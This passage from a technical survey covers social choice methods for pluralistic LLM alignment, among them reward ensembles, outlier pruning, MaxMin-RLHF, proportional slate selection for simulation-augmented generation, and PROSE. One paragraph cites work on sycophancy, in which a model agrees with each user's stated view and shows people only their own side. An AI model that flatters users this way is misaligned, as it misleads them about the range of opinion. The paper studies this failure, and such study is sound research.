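Halpern and colleagues worry that a calibrated ensemble could include rewards that favour behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They give each reward a disagreement score, the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. A reward is an outlier if its score is more than $\beta$ times the lowest achievable score, plus a margin of $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight in an $\varepsilon$-calibrated ensemble, and that a developer can remove them and keep the error below

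$$\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\beta-1}\Big)^2.$$

The second part holds because removing rewards with total weight $w$ and rescaling the rest changes the ensemble's share on any pair by at most $w$.

The procedure in the proof can also remove rewards that are not outliers. It orders the rewards by their distance from the ensemble's own shares and deletes the most distant ones, up to a total weight of $1/(\beta-1)$. In the 200-annotator example, the disagreement scores are 0.29 for ABC, 0.49 for BCA and 0.71 for CBA. With $\beta = 3$ and exact calibration, an outlier needs a score above 0.875, so none of the three is an outlier. But the procedure may delete up to half the weight, and it deletes both minority rewards, leaving only ABC. A developer could instead delete only rewards above the threshold, but this requires knowing the lowest achievable score. For a single prompt, that is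 the score of the Kemeny ranking, which is also NP-hard to find.

Even an exact test for outliers could exclude legitimate minorities, because the score measures how often a reward disagrees, not what it disagrees about. A small religious community might disagree with most people about food, dress and family life without wanting anything harmful, while a reward that agreed with everyone except on rare requests for help with violence would have a low score. Pruning treats distance from other groups as a reason for removal, whereas *MaxMin-RLHF* treats much the same distance as a reason for protection, because it proves that distinctive groups lose most under a single reward.

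Deleting a small group's reward also has little effect on calibration. If the reward has 5 per cent of the weight in an exactly calibrated ensemble, deleting it raises the average squared error by at most 0.0025. One argument for pruning is that a distant reward may represent nobody, like the CBA reward that training produces for the second set of 200 annotators. But a developer cannot tell from pairwise data whether a deleted reward represents a small group or nobody. If the aim is to prevent harmful answers, rules about the answers themselves seem a better filter than a count of disagreements.

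### Learning one reward per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* learns rewards for groups of annotators directly. Its algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward that best explains all of that person's judgments, retrains each reward on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. This requires records of who made each judgment, which pairwise calibration does not use. With these records, each reward represents views that the same people hold across prompts.

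The paper's impossibility theorem gives a minimum for what a group loses when training uses one reward fitted to everyone's data, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. The minimum rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. However, any single policy must leave such a gap when groups want opposite answers, including the one that *MaxMin-RLHF* goes on to train:

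$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The policy does as well as possible for the group with the lowest expected reward, whatever that group's size. Suppose two groups want opposite answers and value them on the same scale. Without the penalty, each answer gets a probability of one half, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. This treats the groups equally, so a very small group gets far more than its proportional share. Which group counts as worst off also depends on each reward's zero point.

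In tests with the model Tulu2-7B and annotators simulated by GPT-4, the algorithm sorted every user correctly by its fourth round. On one dataset, the trained policy beat the original model 57.5 per cent of the time by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A policy trained with a single reward scored 56 and 52 per cent when the two groups had equal numbers of users, and 55 and 45 per cent when the first group had ten times as many. *MaxMin-RLHF* apparently trained its own policy only on equal numbers of users, so these tests do not show how the algorithm handles a small minority.

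*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) tested that case. *MaxMin-RLHF* learns each group's reward from that group's data alone, so a group that supplies 1 per cent of the comparisons gets a reward with about ten times the statistical error of one trained on all of them. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead passes every response through a shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, and learns only a small set of mixing weights for each group. It then maximises the lowest group reward, as before. The table gives the minority's average score on film reviews and maths problems. For film reviews, the minority mostly wanted positive reviews and the majority wanted short ones. For maths problems, the minority mostly wanted guiding questions and the majority wanted brevity. Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on maths problems.

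| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing data helped most when the minority was small, and on the maths problems separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues also state an error bound that shrinks for every group as the total number of comparisons grows. This cannot hold for a group with almost no data, because its mixing weights must be estimated from its own judgments. Zhong and colleagues' bound for a similar model includes a term that depends on each party's own data.

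Other work from 2026 tries to find groups without knowing who belongs to them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes proposals to collect judgments of three responses at a time, because pairwise comparisons alone may not separate the groups. Even three may not be enough, and *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one ranking four responses ABCD and the other BADC. Rankings of any three of these responses would look the same if the groups instead ranked them ABDC and BACD. In general, for the standard model of noisy rankings, $k$ groups cannot be identified from rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses.

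Their remedy is to generate extra responses with the base model and treat them as worse than the ones people ranked. On a dataset where the four "groups" were criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, their method assigned 71 per cent of rankings to the correct group. Three methods based on pairwise comparisons, including *MaxMin-RLHF*, managed about 27 per cent, little better than guessing. With 12 simulated demographic profiles, their method scored 57 per cent and the other three scored 18 to 20 per cent. The extra responses add no new human judgments, so the improvement depends on the assumed form of the groups' rewards and on the assumption that people would rank these responses last. Scores from a trained ranking model supported the second assumption for about 81 per cent of the extra responses.

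Groups that mostly agree are harder to separate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry rankings to simulated data and usually recovers the true rankings, but fails when many rankings are similar or the noise is too strong. Real groups of annotators probably agree on most prompts. Halpern and colleagues object more generally that people's preferences shift with context, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Someone might side with one group on taxes and another on religion, and a method that assigns each person to one reward would misrepresent them on one of those issues. Pairwise calibration avoids this error, but it does not guarantee that any one reward will capture all of a real group's views.

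### Showing, choosing or sampling

Halpern and colleagues train a policy for each reward and describe three ways to use the policies. The table assumes exact calibration.

| Use | Role of the weights | What calibration still guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Show every policy's answer | None | Any preference between two responses that some annotator holds, some reward shares |
| Let the user choose a policy | None | The same, but possibly through a different reward for each pair |
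| Draw a policy at random by weight | Probability of each policy | The drawn reward prefers each response to another as often as annotators do |

If the model shows every answer, a policy with a weight of 0.02 takes up as much space as one with 0.65. A group's favourite may also be missing, because calibration does not determine which responses the rewards rank first. If the ensemble satisfied PSC, its rewards had equal weight, and each policy gave its reward's top response, then any group that fills a quota and ranks the same set of responses above all others would see at least one answer from that set. Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the answers into one consensus statement, but this again leaves only one seat to represent every group.

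Letting users choose a reward can serve even a very small group, as long as one of the rewards represents that group. In the emoji example with rotating rewards, no reward represents the users who want emojis, and such a user would get them on at most four prompts out of ten. Rewards learned for stable groups are better suited to letting users choose. A group's size then affects only whether it gets a reward.

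Of the three uses, only drawing a policy by weight keeps the calibrated proportions. Even then, a policy follows its reward's ranking closely only if the KL penalty is weak, and with three or more responses the answers may not match annotators' first choices. If annotators are split evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA, two equally weighted rewards that rank the responses BAC and CAB are exactly calibrated. But drawing between their policies gives B half the time, although no annotator ranks it first, and never gives A. If calibrated rewards instead voted on each pair of responses, their votes would reproduce the annotators' majorities, and A would win every time in the 200-annotator example.

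The right proportions also depend on whose views the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a claim of pluralism is testable only if it specifies both the aim and the people to compare the model with, such as a country or a subgroup. Pairwise calibration compares the model with the annotators. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that answers should also be judged separately for users who have expressed a particular view. A model that tends to agree with users' stated views could match the population's shares overall while showing each person only their own side.

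## Choosing a representative slate with individual reward functions

An ensemble has to use the same few reward functions for every prompt. A system with a reward function for each person could instead choose a new slate of $k$ responses for every prompt. This setting is closer to ordinary committee voting than any of the earlier ones.

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) proposed simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), which needs such slates. When a user asks whether military service should be mandatory, for example, the model picks a suitable population, such as the user's country. It then queries simulations of individual members, each a language model that answers on that person's behalf. It combines their answers into one response and shows the user whom it consulted. Querying thousands of simulations for every prompt would be slow and expensive, so the model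 has to choose a few. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make this choice proportional.

### What reward PJR+ requires

Let $r_i(p,o)$ be person $i$'s reward from response $o$ to prompt $p$. A group $S$ of at least $\ell\cdot n/k$ people has a claim to $\ell$ places on the slate $Y$. Reward PJR+ compares the slate with every response $c$ that was left off it. For each such group, $\ell$ or more of the responses $o$ in $Y$ must meet the condition

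$$\min_{j\in S} r_j(p,c) \;\le\; \max_{j\in S} r_j(p,o).$$

In words, if everyone in the group values an omitted response at $t$ or more, the slate must contain $\ell$ responses that are each valued at $t$ or more by some member. As with EJR+, the group only has to agree on one response, and the axiom applies at every reward level $t$.

Suppose the 200 annotators in the running example need a slate of three, so the quota is 66.7. The candidate list includes each annotator's favourite, so it contains many copies of A, B and C. Everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. The 130 who rank A first value B at 0.6, the 35 who rank B first value C at 0.4, and the 35 who rank C first value B at 0.7.

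The slate A, A, A fails because the other 70 annotators all value B at 0.7 or more and get nothing from A. B, B, B fails too, because the 130 value A at 1 and get only 0.6 from B. Both A, A, B and A, B, B pass. A, A, C also passes, even though 165 annotators prefer B to C, because the axiom is satisfied as long as some of the 70 value C highly.

### Buying responses as the threshold falls

Kraiczy and colleagues find such a slate with the Reward Expanding Approvals Rule. As in the method of equal shares, each person starts with a budget of 1 and each response costs $n/k$. The rule starts with a high reward threshold and lowers it continuously. A person approves every response they value at or above the current threshold. As soon as the approvers of a response together have $n/k$ left, the rule adds that response to the slate and charges them $n/k$ in total.

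| Threshold | Response bought | Who pays | Total budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The 130 who rank A first | 133.3 |
| 0.7 | B | The 70 who rank A last | 66.7 |
| 0.6 | A second copy of B | Everyone | 0 |

After the first purchase, the 130 have 63.3 left, which is not quite enough for another A, so they spend it on a second B. In practice, this second B might be another survey of the arguments in different words.

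To prove that the slate satisfies reward PJR+, suppose everyone in a group entitled to $\ell$ places values an omitted response at $t$ or more. When the threshold reaches $t$, they all approve this response, so if it is still not bought, they must have less than $n/k$ left. They started with at least $\ell\cdot n/k$, so they spent more than $(\ell-1)\cdot n/k$. Since each response costs $n/k$, they helped pay for at least $\ell$ responses, each of which some member valued at $t$ or more. If the slate fills up before the threshold reaches $t$, the group has spent its whole budget, and the same conclusion follows.

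With $m$ responses, the rule takes time of order $mn\log n$. For 1,000 people and 1,000 responses, this is about ten million steps, ignoring constants. The earlier bound for a distance-based version of the rule was of order $k^2n^4$, or $10^{14}$ steps for a slate of ten. The researchers who introduced that version improved their bound to order $n^2(\log n + k)$ in July 2026.

### A sample that stands for a population

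The rule represents only people whose reward functions the system has. To extend the guarantee to a larger population, Kraiczy and colleagues assume that rewards are factorised. Each response has a vector $\psi(o)$, each person has a vector $\phi_i(p)$ for the prompt, all the vectors have length 1, and

$$r_i(p,o) = \phi_i(p)^\top \psi(o).$$

The reward is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The paper also assumes that for each person some possible response earns the maximum reward of 1.

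Since a higher reward now means a shorter distance, reward PJR+ becomes an axiom about distances. Kalayci and Kempe prove that if people rank responses by distance, the ordinary expanding approvals rule, which uses only these rankings, satisfies a similar distance axiom up to a constant factor. A developer without numerical rewards could therefore still get an approximate guarantee.

For a population of $n_H$ people, the required sample size is

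$$n = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k\,n_H}{\delta} \right\rceil.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every slate that satisfies reward PJR+ for the sample then satisfies an approximate version for the population. For a slate of ten, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the formula gives about 14,200 people for a population of 340 million and about 16,000 for 8 billion. (The paper gives roughly 9,000 for the second case, which would match $\varepsilon = 0.04$.)

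The approximation weakens the guarantee in two ways. A group needs a share of $\ell/k + \varepsilon$ of the population, so it must make up 13 per cent instead of 10 to claim one place in ten. The guaranteed reward also falls. If all members are within an angle $\beta$ of an omitted response, the slate only has to contain $\ell$ responses within $4\beta$ of some member. A group that values the omitted response at 0.985 is guaranteed about 0.77, and one that values it at 0.71 or less is guaranteed nothing.

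### Choosing people before they answer

Sampling still leaves thousands of simulations to query. But if every simulation gives the response its person likes best, each response has the same vector as that person, so choosing among the responses is the same as choosing among the people. The system can therefore run the rule on the people's vectors first and query only the simulations of the $k$ people selected, and the guarantee stays the same.

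Real simulations are imperfect. Let $\alpha$ be the largest angle between any person's vector and the vector of their simulated answer. The slate then contains $\ell$ responses within an angle of

$$\alpha + \beta + \min(\alpha,\beta)$$

of some member of the group. Commercial simulations may also hide people's vectors, so Kraiczy and colleagues train a cheaper model to predict the vector of each simulation's answer. If its largest error is $\eta$, the angle becomes $\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$. For example, with $\beta = 10°$, $\alpha = 10°$ and $\eta = 5°$, the angle is 50 degrees, and a group that values an omitted response at 0.985 is guaranteed only 0.64. Both errors are maxima over everyone in the pool, so a single badly simulated person can weaken the guarantee for everybody.

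### Tests on simulated people

Kraiczy and colleagues tested this last version on political questions and personal advice. The political data came from 310 people who had discussed the 2024 campus protests on Remesh. Their session had only four questions, so the researchers had a language model write 1,000 more on related topics. They simulated each person with Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the person's demographic profile, written opinions and votes. The personal advice came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. This dataset had 992 posts and 4,567 users, and the researchers used 300 of the users to check the slates.

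They compared their method with random selection and with k-means, a standard clustering method that picks one person near the centre of each cluster. K-means can give a large group too few places because each cluster gets one place regardless of its size. If four of six people agree exactly and the other two each want something different, a k-means slate of three gives each opinion one place, although the four fill two quotas and so are entitled to two places.

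In both domains and for every slate size from three to ten, the proportional method satisfied the axiom on a larger share of prompts than either alternative. All three methods did worse as the slate grew, probably because smaller groups were then entitled to representation and prediction errors mattered more. Querying every simulation before selecting the slate satisfied the axiom every time, as the theorem guarantees.

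One question was whether pension fund managers may consider ethical or political factors if this slightly reduces returns. About 80 per cent of the simulated people said yes. For a slate of four, the proportional method selected four very similar answers in favour, because opponents made up less than the 25 per cent needed for a place. K-means selected three answers in favour and one against, which is closer to the actual split. However, it failed reward PJR+, apparently because its three favourable answers were not close enough to those of most supporters. A reader would probably learn more from the k-means slate. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) argues that a small selection should not contain redundant opinions, but reward PJR+ can require them.

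These tests measure how well a slate represents the simulated people, because the researchers had no reward functions for real ones. They treated each simulated answer as exactly what the person wanted, which sets $\alpha$ to zero. This is clearly wrong on Reddit, where the simulator gave the opposite verdict 87 per cent of the time when real users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. A minority with that view would mostly be missing from the simulated answers before selection began, and the slate could still pass the test.

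The 310 people are also a small sample. For a slate of four and a population of 340 million, the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.20, so a group would need about 45 per cent of the population to be sure of one place. This is the worst case, and a sample of this size may do much better in practice.

### Statements written by a language model

Each candidate on these slates is one simulated person's answer, whereas in generative social choice a language model writes statements for whole groups. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) use a version where the slate has a budget of $B$ words and each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people.

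Cost-balanced justified representation (cBJR) requires each person to be assigned to one statement on the slate, with longer statements getting proportionally more people. A slate fails if a group is large enough to justify the length of another statement that all its members value at some level $\theta$ or more, while each of them is assigned to a statement they value below $\theta$. Matching length to support keeps the slate from misrepresenting how opinion is split. If nine of ten people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the majority's opinion gets 90 per cent of the words rather than half.

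The algorithm uses two kinds of query. A generative query returns the statement, up to a given length, that the most people in a group would value at a given level. A discriminative query predicts how much one person values a statement. The algorithm starts at the highest level and tries statements of different lengths. When a statement has enough supporters for its length, the algorithm adds it to the slate and removes those supporters from the pool. When no statement has enough support, the algorithm moves down a level.

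If the model answers every query correctly, the slate satisfies cBJR. Boehmer and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. Suppose its predictions of people's values are off by at most $\beta$ levels. Suppose also that each statement it generates has, at a level up to $\delta$ lower, at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the support of the best statement that uses no more than a fraction $\mu$ of the allowed length. The guarantee then weakens by $2\beta+\delta$ levels, and a group must be $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large to have a claim. With $\beta = \delta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the guarantee weakens by three levels and the group must be 39 per cent larger. No algorithm can improve on the loss of $2\beta+\delta$ levels in the worst case. On a six-level scale, like the one in their experiments, errors of one level would leave a weak guarantee.

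They tested PROSE, an implementation that uses GPT-4o for both queries, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The budget was about 160 words, or two per reviewer and four per resident. The table shows the share of 100 sampled statements that revealed a cBJR violation.

| Method | Birth control, even ratings | Birth control, uneven ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
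|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 19% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 31% | 34% | 20% | 22% |
| One statement per cluster | 30% | 23% | 17% | 37% |
| Single prompt with everyone's text | 65% | 36% | 39% | 13% |
| Single prompt with the topic only | 68% | 41% | 19% | 32% |

On all four datasets, PROSE also had the highest average value for the people represented, though two of the gaps on the obesity data were not statistically significant. The sampled statements came from PROSE's own runs, which may have favoured it because its algorithm had already considered them. GPT-4o also supplied the values used to judge the slates, with a different prompt from PROSE's, so again no real person judged the results.

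Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and at least 9.6 million input tokens. This is acceptable for a public consultation but far too slow for a chatbot, where selecting simulations in advance has a clear advantage.

### Repairing a slate from complaints

Real people could help correct a slate without first reporting all their preferences. In *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback*, Connor (2026) studied a system that proposes a slate and is told whether the slate violates an axiom. If it does, a group with an unmet claim names an omitted response that all its members approve.

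For PJR+, the approval version of the axiom above, the system can keep every response that a group has named and fill the other places arbitrarily. It reaches a proportional slate after at most $k$ rejections, no matter how many people or responses there are. To see why, suppose a group with a claim to $\ell$ places complains. Any member who also belonged to an earlier complaining group approves the response that group named, which is now on the slate. The new group approves fewer than $\ell$ responses on the slate, so it overlaps with at most $\ell-1$ earlier groups.

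Now take the most recent group and set aside the earlier groups that overlap with it, which accounts for at most $\ell$ complaints. Repeat this with the remaining groups. The chosen groups have no members in common, so their claims add up to at most $k$ places, and so there are at most $k$ complaints. Connor also proves that no method, even a randomized one, can guarantee fewer.

EJR+ is harder because the system may have to drop a response that a group named earlier. Suppose one of two people approves $p_1$ and $c$, the other approves $p_2$ and $c$, and the slate has two places. After each person has complained once, the slate contains $p_1$ and $p_2$. They can still complain together, because they are entitled to two places and both approve $c$, but each approves only one response on the slate.

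If each complaint also identifies the group and the size of its claim, the best deterministic method needs between order $k^{3/2}$ and order $k^2\log k$ rejections in the worst case. For a slate of ten, Connor's bounds are 22 and 292 rejections. If each complaint identifies only the response, replacing a random member of the slate with that response takes at most order $k^2\log k$ rejections on average.

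The proof for PJR+ does not depend on the number of candidates, so it seems to cover responses that nobody sampled, provided people's approvals stay fixed. This could help a minority that the simulations missed. But the complaints must be truthful, and someone has to find groups large enough to have a claim. Ten rounds of this might be reasonable for one disputed question, but not for every prompt a chatbot receives.

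### Merging the slate into one answer

Kraiczy and colleagues leave SAGE's last step, combining the selected answers into a single response, for future work. Reward PJR+ guarantees that certain responses are on the slate, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how people would value a text based on them.

Suppose rewards are factorised and two equal groups have opposite vectors. A slate of two can give each group a response with a reward of 1. But a single response with a reward of $t$ for one group has a reward of $-t$ for the other, so no single response can have a positive reward for both. If the groups' vectors were at right angles, a response halfway between them would give each group a reward of about 0.71. The loss from using a single response therefore depends on how strongly the groups disagree.

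A developer could instead place the selected statements one after another in a single text. Boehmer and colleagues consider it natural to assume that such a text is worth at least the sum of the values of its parts. They use only positive values, so under this assumption, adding a statement that someone hates could never make the text worse for that person. This may hold for a list of viewpoints labelled with their levels of support, but it is less plausible for an answer the model presents as its own advice.

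A language model that writes the final text may also give less space to minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked models to summarise 1,000 opinions on tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. Every model's summaries represented people less well if they had described their own view as a minority opinion. Merging ten selected answers may be easier than summarising every opinion at once, as those models had to. Giving each selected answer a fixed share of the words would at least keep the model from dropping any. But if the final text has to take one position, only guarantees for a single response, such as the proportional veto core, still apply.
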